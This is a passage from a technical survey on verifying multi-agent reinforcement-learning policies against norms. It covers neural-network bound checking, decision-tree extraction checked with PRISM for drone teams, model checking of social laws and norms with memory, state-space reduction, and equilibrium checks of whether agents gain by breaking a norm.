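Suppose the claim is that z is at most 2 after three steps. Since a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 2, the difference a − b is at most 1. The upper bounds on z after one, two and three steps are therefore 1, 2 and 3, and the last is too high to prove the claim. But z always stays at 0, because a is never larger than b. The bounds are too loose because they combine a = 1 with b = 0, and no input produces both. If the bounds prove a claim, it is true, but a claim they fail to prove may be true or false.

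Integer programming removes the looseness. It treats each unit as a switch that is on when its input is positive and off otherwise, and searches for switch settings and inputs that break the claim. If none exist, the claim is proved. But each extra unit doubles the number of possible settings, and each time step adds another copy of the network. Hosseini and colleagues use bound propagation to fix some switches in advance. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the switch for b is always on. For a single agent landing a spacecraft, checking claims about the spacecraft's angle after ten steps took seven to nine minutes with both methods combined, and 23 to 37 minutes with integer programming alone.

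Claims with a deadline are decidable, which means an algorithm can always settle them given enough time. Checking a claim about ten steps requires only ten copies of the network. Claims without a deadline are undecidable in general for agents with memory, because a recurrent network whose memory holds numbers of unlimited precision can imitate any computer program. An analyst could build a network that runs a given program and outputs a large number only if the program stops. A method that could always decide whether such an output eventually appears could also decide whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the question is decidable there in principle, but a memory of 16 numbers with 32 bits each has 2⁵¹² possible values, too many to check one by one.

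The theorem shows that no method works for every network, but many particular cases can still be checked. Hosseini and colleagues use three techniques for these. One examines all runs of up to k steps, another looks for loops, and the third looks for an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave.

| Claim | How to prove it | How to refute it |
|---|---|---|
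| Something is always true | Find an invariant in which it is true | Find a violation within k steps |
| Something eventually happens | Show that every run reaches it within k steps | Find a run that loops without it, or an invariant that excludes it |

The pond has a simple invariant, "the stock is at level 1 or 2". Play starts at one of these levels. If both agents comply, a step from level 2 leads to level 1, and a step from level 1 leads to level 1 or 2, so the stock never runs out. If the agents have memory, the invariant must also specify which memory values can occur, and finding such a set is the hard part. Each technique may return "unknown".

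As printed, the loop-search algorithm can report loops that don't exist, because it reports one whenever the states reachable at one step overlap with those reachable at an earlier step. Suppose runs can start at A or B, A leads to B, and B leads to the goal. Every run reaches the goal, but the algorithm reports a loop because B is reachable both at the start and after one step. A correct search must report a loop only when a single run returns to a state and memory it has already been in, which is how the paper's own text defines a loop.

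Hosseini and colleagues used direct reasoning to prove that a network with two layers of 16 memory units keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. They had to replace the trigonometric functions in the cart's physics with linear pieces, so this too is a proof about a model of the environment. They also tested teams of two and four agents that should spread out over landmarks, using networks with two layers of eight memory units. The runs had at most nine steps, and checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. They checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, but not whether the team occupies all the landmarks, which is the cooperative part of the task.

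Memory causes another difficulty, because a loose bound on it includes values that no real history could produce, and a network may misbehave only on those. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents navigating a 4-by-4 grid broke a collision rule in about 24% of memory states drawn at random, but in only 1.4% of the states that could arise. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The exact method took under four minutes on the 4-by-4 grid and more than 17 on an 8-by-8 grid, and did not finish a 16-by-16 grid in 45 minutes.

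### From drone networks to PRISM

Farooq and Iqbal applied the full decision-tree method, starting with trained networks and ending with checked formulas. Their drones must capture three fixed targets on the grid within 200 steps. Each drone senses targets up to two cells away and sends one of 128 possible messages to drones within eight cells. The team earns 10 points per target and 100 more for capturing all three. It loses 1 point per collision and a small amount per step.

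They recorded 100,000 decisions from 1,000 runs and fitted one tree per drone. Trees built on the 14 raw numbers that a drone observes matched the network 78.2% of the time. Adding distances and other spatial features raised this to 89.4%, adding messages raised it to 94.7%, and adding features of the task, such as which targets the team has captured, raised it to 97.9%. Much of the fidelity therefore came from features the researchers designed by hand. The 97.9% figure is for teams of five. It was 98.2% for teams of three and 96.8% for teams of seven.

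A typical tree has about 1,800 questions, too many for anyone to read it as a norm like "harvest on your turn". Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract only the branches that lead to likely collisions. These branches have 8 to 15 questions.

They then translated the trees into the input language of PRISM, a widely used checker for probabilistic models. Every question in a tree has to be expressed in the model's whole-number variables, so "is the distance at most 3.5?" becomes "is the squared distance at most 12?" Questions about the past need extra variables, such as a list of the last five actions. At the end of each branch, the model takes the tree's action with a probability measured on fresh data, which averages 0.94 across branches. Otherwise, it takes one of the other actions at random.

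Even two drones have about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ possible combinations of position, message and other variables, but PRISM needs to store only the roughly 160,000 they can reach. A model of the whole team would still be too large, so the researchers checked for collisions one pair of drones at a time and added up the risks. The sum is a valid upper limit on the team's collision risk if each pair's risk is correct. They checked the other properties on single drones or on groups within message range. The full check took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours and 46 minutes for seven.

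Two of the 18 properties failed for the five-drone team:

- Capturing all three targets within 200 steps. The probability was 43.8%, and the threshold was 50%.
- Role differentiation. The probability was 68.8%, and the threshold was 75%.

The second failure is closer to the subject of norms, since a division of labour is a shared rule about who does what. Farooq and Iqbal attribute it partly to the trees having no feature for assigned roles, so the drones specialise when an opportunity arises and not by plan. But if the trees lack that feature, the networks might divide the work better than the trees do. The published comparison of trees and networks covers six of the 18 properties, and division of labour is not among them.

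The design of the agents also affects how well extraction works. The researchers repeated the process with two other kinds of drone that send continuous messages, which they had to sort into 128 groups before PRISM could handle them. Fidelity fell to 86.3% for one kind, with 14 properties holding, and to 84.7% for the other, with 13 holding, although both did the task almost as well as the first kind. A developer who plans to verify a team could therefore choose a limited set of messages from the start.

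### The error in the neighbour model

When Farooq and Iqbal check a pair of drones, the rest of the team still affects what the pair does. They model the other drones from a separate set of recorded runs. They sort situations into 48 types by region of the grid, number of neighbours and distance, and estimate how a drone tends to move in each type. Four types never occurred in the recordings, and the typical type had 87 samples.

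This is an estimate of average behaviour, and the researchers say they do not claim conservative bounds. Unlike a conservative model, whose errors would always overstate the danger, an estimated model can err in either direction. If it makes the neighbours too predictable, the collision figure will be too low.

Their worst-case allowance for this error was 1.68 percentage points for seven drones, enough to take the total past the 1% limit. The researchers reached it by allowing 0.08 points for each of the 21 pairs. The collision figure for the whole team had changed by 0.08 points when they halved the number of recorded runs, and they treated this change as an error in every pair. Their estimates for single pairs range from 0.008% to 0.042%, so an error of 0.08 points would be two to ten times as large as the risk it applies to. If the 0.08 is an error in the total, the seven-drone figure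 rises only from 0.41% to 0.49%, which is below the limit. Neither version is a true worst case, because halving the data shows how much the estimate depends on the amount of data but gives little evidence about whether 48 types of situation are enough to describe a drone's neighbours.

For three drones, the whole team fits into a single model, which gives a collision probability of 0.10%. Adding up the results for each pair gives 0.12%, which is reassuringly close. The researchers also propose a sounder method, which replaces each estimated probability with a 99% confidence interval and uses PRISM to find the worst case within the intervals. They expect this to raise the five-drone collision bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%, assuming intervals 0.03 to 0.05 wide. But with 87 samples, a 99% interval of the kind they propose is at least 0.059 wide, so the bound could well be higher than 0.8%.

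### How small disagreements add up

A fidelity of 97.9% sounds high, but it is a figure for single decisions, and a run has up to 200 of them per drone. If disagreements were independent of each other, the chance that a tree and its network agree throughout a run would be

0.979²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4%. The average run would contain about four disagreements for each drone. At the 96.8% measured for seven-drone teams, the chance of full agreement falls to about 0.15%.

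Farooq and Iqbal state a general bound that does not need independence. Imagine running the network and the tree from the same starting point with the same chance events. The two runs are identical until the first disagreement, so the network can cause a collision that the tree avoids only if they have already disagreed. The chance of at least one disagreement is at most the number of steps H times the disagreement rate ε. This gives

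p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H × ε.

With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the second term is 4.2. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound gives no information about the drones, as the researchers acknowledge.

To keep the added risk to 1% over 200 steps, ε would have to be at most 0.01 / 200 = 0.00005, or one disagreement in 20,000 decisions. That is about 400 times lower than the measured rate. If the 1% must also cover the tree's own 0.3% risk, the limit falls to 0.000035. These limits assume that only one drone's network can differ from its tree. If all five can, there are 1,000 decisions per run, and each drone's rate has to be below 0.000007.

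Such a low rate is hard to measure. The researchers tested fidelity on 20,000 decisions, where a rate of 0.00005 would produce one disagreement on average. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, an analyst would need about 60,000 independent decisions with no disagreements. Decisions from the same run are not independent, so the number needed would be higher.

### Why the outcomes can still match

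The measured outcomes are much closer than the bound suggests. Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes and compared the results with PRISM's figures for the trees:

| Property (five drones) | Tree | Network | Difference, in points | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A collision occurs | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
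| Drones always keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

The researchers write that the differences in the safety properties are all within the 95% margins, but in their own results all six differences are larger than their margins, so the trees and the networks do behave differently. The differences in safety are small, though, and the network did better than the tree in every row. The paper doesn't explain why these drones have a task success rate of 73.8% when they captured all the targets in only 48.2% of the simulated episodes.

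The outcomes can be close because most disagreements are harmless. A drone that has to go up and to the right can make the two moves in either order, so a tree that picks the other order gets a lower fidelity score even though the drone arrives at the same place. Only 7% of disagreements happened within two cells of another drone, where a wrong move could cause a collision. At about four disagreements per drone in a full run, each drone has roughly one dangerous disagreement every three or four runs, and most of those don't lead to a crash. A much larger share, 68%, happened in crowded areas with at least three neighbours in message range, which fits the larger differences in capturing targets. Errors can also cancel out, since a network may avoid some of the tree's collisions and cause others.

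The fidelity score does not establish any of this. For example, two pairs of networks could each agree in 97.9% of decisions with a tree that states the pond's turn-taking norm exactly. If the first pair departs from the tree only by missing a harvest at level 2, it loses some reward but never empties the pond. If the second pair departs only by harvesting at level 1, it has about a 99% chance of emptying the pond within 100 steps. PRISM would return the same proof for both pairs because it checks only the tree.

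Simulation would quickly tell these two pairs apart, so the drone comparison is good evidence. However, it covers only the sampled episodes, in which drones started at random positions. Drones that started in a cluster might spend far more time in crowded areas, where trees and networks disagree most, and Farooq and Iqbal note that their results do not cover such starts. The comparison also provides evidence for the safety claim that does not depend on the tree, since the simulated networks collided in 0.2% of episodes. The tree makes it possible to search for rare paths that 10,000 episodes might miss, but the network's rare paths may differ from the tree's.

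To prove that the tree matches the network, an analyst would have to compare them in every reachable state instead of a sample. For the pond, this takes four queries per agent. The PRISM model of a pair of drones has about 160,000 reachable states, which is few enough to query. But a drone's action also depends on messages from the rest of the team and on anything its network remembers, which the model only approximates.

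## Checking that obeying the norm produces cooperation

An analyst who has a written norm, a finite model of the environment and a formula for cooperation can use a model checker to test whether the norm is effective. The analyst restricts the model to behaviour that obeys the norm, then runs the checker on the restricted model.

### Deleting what the norm forbids

For the pond, the procedure has three steps:

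1. List the states and transitions. The pond has five states, and in each one the two agents can combine their actions in four ways, so the list has 20 entries. Each entry gives the possible next states and their probabilities.
2. Delete the joint actions that the norm forbids. Turn-taking leaves one joint action in each of the four states where fish remain. It has no instructions for an empty pond, but nothing the agents do there matters.
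3. Compute whether the formula holds. For "the stock never collapses", the program searches the remaining transitions in the same way as for an induced Markov chain. It reaches only the four states with fish, so under perfect compliance collapse is unreachable.

Some norms, such as "toss a shared coin to decide who harvests at level 2", leave an action to chance. For these norms, the analyst reweights the transitions instead of deleting them. In the coin example, each agent's harvest is given probability 0.5.

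Other norms only prohibit things and leave the agents a choice. The program then has to look for the worst behaviour that still counts as obedient. Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, describes the usual method, value iteration. Let xₖ(s) be the highest probability of collapse within k steps from state s. It is always 1 if the pond is already empty. In every other state it starts at x₀(s) = 0, and each further round computes

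xₖ(s) = max over permitted joint actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. To find the lowest probability of something good, the program takes the minimum instead.

Suppose the pond norm only prohibited harvesting at level 1 and harvesting out of turn. The highest probability of collapse would be 0, so the survival claim would hold. But the lowest probability that agent 1 ever harvests would also be 0, because both agents could wait forever without breaking either rule. To guarantee harvests, the norm must also require each agent to harvest when the stock is at level 2 and it is that agent's turn.

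Fernandez and colleagues consider a narrower range of behavior by obedient agents, assuming that each agent also follows an optimal plan for its simplified world. Their algorithm first finds all the actions that are optimal for each agent's own plan. Then, for each agent, it finds the combination of those actions that leaves that agent worst off. The α in their guarantee is the lowest ratio, among the agents, of this worst payoff to the payoff the agent expected.

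The tests used grids two cells wide and of varying length. When agents had to swap corners, α was low because each agent could change rows at many equally good points, and some combinations of these choices led to a crash. A law that made agents move clockwise and change rows as late as possible brought α back to 1 when moves never failed. When moves could fail, none of the laws tested gave a perfect guarantee.

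They also tried a law against fast moves in a version where only those moves can go wrong. The law is perfectly robust for agents in separate lanes, but slow moves reduce their payoff more than fast ones do. When fast moves worked 60% or 80% of the time, the law helped agents travelling in opposite lanes and made no difference to agents travelling in parallel. For agents swapping corners clockwise, it helped on short grids and hurt on long ones. An analyst should therefore check both the payoff a law guarantees and whether agents get what they planned for.

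Deletion must also leave every agent something to do. If a state had no outgoing transitions, every run that reached it would end there, and a claim about all later runs could be true only because there are none. In *I Would If I Could*, Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026) prevent this by letting an agent keep all its actions in a state if the norm would otherwise delete every one of them. A norm forbidding both "harvest" and "wait" at level 1 would therefore leave both available.

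### From social laws to logics of normative systems

Shoham and Tennenholtz introduced social laws for artificial agents in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992). In *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), they wanted laws that would let programs by different programmers coexist, and used mobile robots as an example. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) treat a social law as a restriction on actions that agents must obey. In this early work, a law succeeded if each agent could still reach its own goals without interference from the others.

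Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge (2007) let the designer state any goal as a logical formula. They define a social law as a goal formula paired with a list of the actions each agent may not take in each state. The law is effective if the goal holds in every state that the agents can still reach after the designer removes the forbidden transitions. Galimullin and colleagues prove that a model checker can test this with a single formula, which first removes the forbidden actions and then states the goal. They also show that checking formulas of this kind is P-complete, so the time needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the model and the formula.

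In one example, two robots carry an oxygen tank through a ring of three areas: a salon, a patient's room and a warm balcony. The tank moves only if both robots go the same way. The first robot can move left or right, but the second can only move left, and the route left from the salon crosses the balcony. The designer gives the second robot the ability to move right and stops the first from moving left until the tank has reached the patient. The model checker then confirms that, whatever the robots do, the tank cannot enter the balcony before it reaches the room. However, the formula it checks does not require the tank to arrive, so it is still true if the second robot keeps trying to go left and the tank stays in the salon.

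All this work assumes that the agents obey. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that this assumption is weak when different designers build the agents, since obeying some laws might then be irrational. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011) adds that a designer may be unable to foresee every law that adaptive agents will need, and suggests combining laws set in advance with efficient re-checking after the agents learn. For a learned norm, all the checking comes after learning, but the deletion step is the same.

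### Static norms and norms with memory

A static norm depends only on the current state of the environment, so it forbids the same actions whenever that state recurs. A norm with memory also depends on a record of earlier events. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, define a norm with memory by four parts:

- a finite set Q of normative states, which are the possible contents of the record
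- a starting record q₀
- a function that gives the forbidden joint actions for each environment state and record
- a rule that updates the record when the environment changes.

A static norm is the special case where Q has only one member. To check a norm with memory, the analyst pairs every environment state in S with every record in Q. The pair (s, q) leads to (s′, q′) if a joint action permitted under q takes the environment from s to s′ and the update rule then turns q into q′. The pond has five states because three stock levels and two possible turns make six pairs, and the two with an empty pond can count as one.

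Obligations with deadlines also require memory. In Jensen (2015), *Model Checking AORTA*, a borrower who takes out a book has a duty to return it, and the program records whether the borrower has met that duty or missed the deadline, which cannot be determined from the book's current location alone.

Huang and colleagues prove that no static norm can achieve certain goals. In their example, a producer makes one item at a time for two consumers. Both consumers request an item, the producer serves one of them, and that consumer immediately asks again, so the state in which both are waiting keeps recurring. The goal requires both that every request can be met (some possible future meets it) and that every request will be met (all possible futures meet it).

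| Norm when both consumers are waiting | Every request can be met | Every request will be met |
|---|---|---|
| Never serve consumer 1 | no | no |
| Never serve consumer 2 | no | no |
| Serve either one | yes | no |
| Serve them in rotation | yes | yes |

The first three rows are the only static norms available. Two of them each shut out one consumer permanently, and the third, "serve either one", allows the producer to choose the same consumer every time. Rotation works because the norm records whose turn it is. A queue that serves consumers in the order they asked also works. Huang and colleagues extend the result to several producers, but their rotation rule for that case, as printed, requires a producer to serve the consumer whose turn it is even if that consumer has not asked it for anything. The rule works if it means "serve that consumer first if it is waiting".

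The impossibility result depends on two features of the example. First, a served consumer has to ask again at once. If it could delay, the static norm "do not ask again while the other is waiting" would be enough, because the environment's state would show who had just been served. Second, the logic, CTL, has no probabilities and counts every possible future, however unlikely. If the producer tossed a fair coin each time, a consumer would miss ten servings in a row with probability 1/1,024, and the producer would meet every request with probability 1 without needing memory.

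Memory still helps when there is a deadline. In the pond, a shared coin toss at level 2 would give each agent half the harvest on average. But just after a harvest, the stock can return to level 2 at most three times in the next five steps, so with the coin toss, agent 1's chance of getting a turn in those steps is at most 87.5%. With turn-taking, the chance is 99.6%, which is enough for the 99% claim.

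Huang and colleagues assume that all agents know the norm, and their model has a single shared record of whose turn it is. Trained agents would each keep their own. Suppose each pond agent switches its record when it notices a harvest. If agent 1 harvests and agent 2 fails to notice, each will think it is the other's turn, and both will wait forever. If agent 1's record fails to switch instead, both will harvest next time and empty the pond. To cover these cases, the model needs a separate record for each agent, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations instead of six.

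A newcomer may also be unable to learn the record by watching. With one producer and consumers that always ask again immediately, rotation and the queue produce the same sequence of events. The newcomer can tell them apart if it can cancel a request and ask again. Huang and colleagues show that checking whether a newcomer will eventually recognise the norm, however it behaves, takes polynomial time. Checking whether it could do so by choosing its moves well is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe to be much harder.

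Verifying a norm with memory is ordinary model checking on the paired states. For CTL, the standard algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the paired model multiplied by the length of the formula. Checking PCTL claims also takes polynomial time in the size of the model, although the program has to solve equations for the probabilities. Finding a suitable norm is harder, and Huang and colleagues show that it is EXPTIME-complete when the norm may have memory. They also note that a norm may need exponentially many records in the worst case, and a norm that large would be slow to check even with a fast algorithm.

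### When agents misread the stock

Perfect compliance makes collapse impossible in the pond, but a small error rate can make it certain. Suppose that at each step at level 1 there is a total probability of 0.01 that some agent misreads the stock as level 2 and harvests. With probability 0.99 nobody harvests, and the stock then regrows with probability 0.9. From level 1, the next state is therefore

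- empty, with probability 0.01
- level 2, with probability 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891
- still level 1, with probability 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099.

Let c be the probability that the pond collapses before the stock gets back to level 2. Either it collapses at this step, or the stock stays at level 1 and the agents face the same risk again:

c = 0.01 + 0.099c, so c = 0.01 / 0.901 ≈ 0.011.

Each cycle of harvest and recovery therefore has about a 1.1% chance of ending in collapse. The chance of surviving 100 cycles is

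(1 − c)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33.

For the probability of collapse at any time in the future, let u be its value at level 1 and v its value at level 2. A harvest at level 2 always leads to level 1, so v = u. The other equation is

u = 0.01 + 0.891v + 0.099u.

Replacing v with u gives u = 0.01 + 0.99u, so u = 1, and eventual collapse is certain. The exact error rate does not matter, because a finite Markov chain reaches the empty pond with probability 1 if every reachable state has some path to it and the chain cannot leave it.

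To check a claim with a deadline, the program applies the two equations repeatedly, starting with both values at 0. After 100 rounds, the equations give a 41% chance of collapse within 100 steps, far above the 1% limit set earlier. To stay below 1%, the agents would have to misread and harvest at most about once every 5,200 steps at level 1.

Repeating the equations can give badly wrong answers for claims without a deadline. If the error rate were 1 in 10 million, the first round would change u from 0 to 0.0000001. A program that stops once a round changes the values by less than a millionth would stop there and report almost no risk, although the true answer is 1. To improve accuracy, Parker mentions interval iteration, which computes a lower and an upper bound and stops when they are close together. Checking first whether every state has a path to collapse also avoids the mistake.

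### How the number of states grows

The pond has few states, but the number grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of ten agents has 100 local states, covering things such as its position and memory, there are

100¹⁰ = 10²⁰

joint states. A program that examined a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years. In the game where agents collect flags while avoiding cameras, El Mqirmi and colleagues count about 15,000 states for one agent and 820 million for three.

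A norm can make many joint states unreachable. Suppose ten agents take turns at the pond and each keeps its own record of whose turn it is. There are 3 × 10¹⁰ combinations of stock and records. Under perfect compliance the records always agree, so only 20 of them can occur (two stock levels with ten possible turns each). If individual records can be wrong, many more become reachable. A proof that assumes perfect compliance may therefore be easy even when a proof that allows for errors is too large to run.

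Model checkers also save space by compressing states, for example into decision diagrams, which store shared patterns only once. Parker reports that this works well for probabilistic models, but that it is unclear how to adapt it to games where agents choose simultaneously, because the program has to solve a small game in every state. If the norm settles every action, there are no such games to solve. When compression isn't enough, the analyst has to check a smaller model and show that the result also holds for the full one.

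### Symmetry

If agents are interchangeable, the model only has to record how many agents are in each local state. For ten agents with 100 local states each, this reduces 10²⁰ states to about 4 × 10¹³, which is still too many to list. The reduction is much larger when there are many agents with few local states. For 100 agents with three local states each, the number falls from about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 5,151.

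The verdict on the reduced model carries over to the full model only if swapping any two agents leaves the transition probabilities and the formula unchanged. The collapse calculation above used this kind of symmetry. Its equations leave out whose turn it is, which is valid for a claim about collapse because both agents follow the same rule. It would not be valid for a claim about agent 1's harvests, because the reduced model does not distinguish agent 1 from agent 2.

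Separately trained networks are rarely interchangeable, because each has its own weights and may make different mistakes. Agents that share one network are more likely to be interchangeable, provided they have the same role and start under the same conditions.

### Decomposition

An analyst can also check one agent at a time, replacing the others with an assumption about their behaviour, and then prove that the others satisfy that assumption. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

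In the pond, the analyst could prove that agent 1 harvests only at level 2 and only on its turn, as long as agent 2 has done so up to now, and then prove the same for agent 2. The argument is valid even though it looks circular. If the norm were ever broken, there would be a first step at which an agent broke it, and the two proofs show that neither agent could do so at that step.

The same argument fails for claims that something will eventually happen. Suppose agent 1 will clean the river if agent 2 eventually does, and agent 2 will clean it if agent 1 eventually does. Both statements are true even if neither agent ever cleans it. For such claims, the analyst needs an order of events, such as agent 1 cleaning first regardless of what agent 2 does.

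The assumption must also cover everything the other agents might do. A model of their average behaviour, like the one in the drone study, is not enough, because it may leave out the behaviour that causes a failure. When each agent has some probability of breaking its part, the analyst can add up these probabilities, as with the pairs of drones.

Parker says progress has been limited on assume-guarantee methods for probabilistic model checking and on methods that count interchangeable agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, still lists assume-guarantee contracts between agents as a research direction.

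### Abstraction

Abstraction merges states that differ only in details irrelevant to the claim. If an analyst merged levels 1 and 2 of the pond into "fish remain", one harvest could lead either to "fish remain" or to the empty pond. If the merged model keeps both possibilities, it includes every run of the original model, so anything proved never to happen in the merged model never happens in the original either. But the merged model would show a path to collapse even under turn-taking, where the original has none. An analyst who finds a counterexample like this has to check it against the original model and, if it doesn't occur there, separate the merged states.

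For exact probabilities, the two models must match more closely. El Mqirmi and colleagues use a relation called stutter bisimulation, which requires matching states to have the same labels. Each step in one model must also have a counterpart of one or more steps in the other that reaches matching states with the same probabilities. Their algorithm starts by grouping all states with the same labels. It splits a group if one state has a transition that another state in the group cannot match, and repeats this until no group needs splitting.

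Because one step may correspond to several, the guarantee does not cover claims about the number of steps. El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that their abstraction preserves PCTL formulas without "next" or "until, within n steps". The guarantee would therefore cover "the pond eventually collapses" but not "the pond collapses within 100 steps".

If the analyst treats each cycle of harvest and recovery in the pond as one abstract step, the abstract model gives a 67% chance of collapse within 100 steps at the misreading rate above. The real chance is 41%, because 100 cycles take about 211 real steps on average. The abstract model and the original both correctly show that collapse is certain eventually.

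The chance that a camera catches an agent depends on how the agent moves, so El Mqirmi and colleagues used the highest chances of capture to check safety and the lowest to check performance. Only one of 1,000 candidate joint policies for the abstract model met all the requirements, and they then trained agents to follow it.

In tests, the trained agents were safer than the abstract model had predicted. Agent 2, for example, was captured 11.8% of the time, compared with a predicted 29.7%. Performance was slightly worse than predicted, with agent 1 reaching the goal 98.6% of the time instead of always. These results all met the original thresholds, but a requirement that agent 1 reach the goal at least 99% of the time would have passed the check and failed in the tests. To guarantee performance, the analyst has to check it under the highest chances of capture too.

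## Checking that no agent gains by breaking the norm

The checks so far restrict the model to obedient behaviour, so they cannot show whether an agent would gain by breaking the norm. If it would, an agent that keeps training can learn to break the norm, and a competitor can build an agent that breaks it from the start. In the helping game, "always help" is effective but unstable because an agent gains by breaking it.

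### Computing the best deviation

To test one agent, the analyst fixes the policies of all the others. They then behave like part of the environment, and the game becomes a decision problem for a single agent. Let r(s, a) be the agent's expected reward for action a in state s, and P(s, a, s′) the probability of moving to state s′, both with the others' behaviour included. The best payoff W that the agent can get satisfies

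W(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) · W(s′) ].

The payoff V from keeping to the norm satisfies the same equation with the norm's action in place of the maximum. If W equals V in every state, the agent cannot gain by breaking the norm in any of them. The analyst repeats this check for each agent, or does it once if the agents are interchangeable. A team of ten needs at most ten single-agent calculations, although each may involve very many joint states.

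Whenever rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, it is enough to check one-step deviations. If an agent never gains by breaking the norm for one step and then returning to it, it won't gain from a longer deviation either.

If agents remember past events, the state must include their memory. If the deviator sees only part of the state, its best policy is harder to compute. The analyst can instead assume that it sees the whole state, because a deviator that gains nothing with full information also gains nothing with less. Trained networks are seldom exactly optimal, so in practice the analyst sets a tolerance ε and checks that W exceeds V by no more than ε. Game theorists call the result an ε-Nash equilibrium.

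### The discount factor that keeps the pond alive

In the pond, the incentive to break the norm is strongest at level 1 just after an agent's turn. Harvesting then gives the agent a reward of 1 and ends the game. If the agent complies, it has to wait for the stock to regrow, the other agent to harvest, and the stock to regrow again.

Let k be the present value of a reward of 1 that arrives when the stock next reaches level 2. From level 1, the stock regrows with probability 0.9 and otherwise the wait starts again, so

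k = γ(0.9 + 0.1k), which gives k = 0.9γ / (1 − 0.1γ).

Let A be a complying agent's payoff at level 2 on its own turn, B its payoff at level 2 on the other's turn, and C its payoff at level 1 just after its own harvest. Then

- A = 1 + γC, because the agent harvests and the stock drops to level 1
- B = γkA, because the other agent's harvest takes one step and the stock then regrows
- C = kB, because the stock has to regrow before the other agent's turn.

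Substituting the first two equations into the third gives C = γk²(1 + γC), and therefore

C = γk² / (1 − γ²k²).

At γ = 0.9, k is about 0.89 and C is about 1.99, so complying is worth almost twice as much as the immediate harvest. At γ = 0.7, C is only 0.41, and the agent does better by emptying the pond. The two options are worth the same when γ(1 + γ)k² = 1, which occurs at a γ of about 0.83.

An agent can also be tempted at two other moments, and each of these harvests likewise pays 1 and ends the game:

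| Moment | Complying, γ = 0.9 | Complying, γ = 0.7 | Lowest γ at which complying beats harvesting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, just after own turn | 1.99 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Level 2, the other's turn | 2.24 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Level 1, just before own turn | 2.48 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Skipping one's own harvest only delays the reward, so the norm is stable above 0.83 and unstable below it.

Testing one step at a time shows whether an agent can gain by deviating, but not which deviation is best. At γ = 0.7, an agent at level 1 just before its own turn gets 1 by harvesting immediately. It gets 1.15 if it waits for the stock to regrow, harvests on its turn as an obedient agent would, and then strips the pond at the next step. The analyst has to solve the full equation for W to find plans like this.

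The threshold also assumes that the partner always complies. If the partner harvests by mistake in 10% of steps at level 1, waiting becomes riskier and the required γ rises to about 0.875. A norm that is stable when every agent follows it perfectly can therefore be unstable among trained agents that sometimes break it.

The developer chooses γ as a training setting, often to make learning faster or steadier, and not based on anything about the fish. Whether the norm can last nevertheless depends on γ. A network that has stopped training no longer uses a discount factor, so the check should use the γ of whoever might deviate. For agents that keep learning, this is their training setting. If a rival company might enter its own agent, the analyst has to guess the company's γ or prove stability for a range of values.

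### Threats that nobody would carry out

A Nash equilibrium only requires that no agent gains by deviating when play begins in the initial state. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the same from every state, including states that agents never reach if they follow the norm. In the pond example, the two tests give the same result because agents that take turns reach every state in which the pond has fish.

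Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection can disagree when a norm relies on punishment. In the berry world without the built-in bonus, an agent loses 20 points for hitting an offender. Suppose the norm is "avoid the forbidden berry and hit anyone who eats it". If all agents comply, nobody has to hit anyone and lose those points, so the norm can be a Nash equilibrium. But once somebody eats the berry, a punisher does better to hold back unless doing so lowers its later rewards. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, prefer subgame perfection because Nash equilibria can rest on such "non-credible threats". Learning agents explore and make mistakes, so they will sometimes reach the states where a threat has to be carried out.

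Brice and colleagues study how to check strategies that are already given, which is the problem an analyst has after training. Their method builds a "deviation game" that compares a run in which every player keeps to the given strategies with a run in which one player departs from them. The strategies fail if that player can do better by departing. The check takes polynomial time for four of the five kinds of payoff they study, including discounted rewards. The result does not apply directly to the pond, because their games have no chance events and only one player moves at a time. The comparison of V and W follows the same idea, though.

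Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, allow chance events and randomised strategies but require a fixed number of steps. They found that subgame-perfect equilibria are easier to verify than Nash equilibria, even though subgame perfection is the stronger property. Verifying a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory, while verifying a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case.

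The shortcut described above suggests why. For subgame perfection, the analyst can test single-step deviations in every state independently. For a Nash check, the analyst must ignore beneficial deviations in states that no worthwhile plan reaches, and so has to work out the deviator's best plan step by step. Rajasekaran and Vardi measure difficulty relative to the size of a very compact description, in which a horizon of a million steps takes only 20 binary digits and each agent's memory is listed separately. Either check is immediate for a game as small as the pond.

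### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

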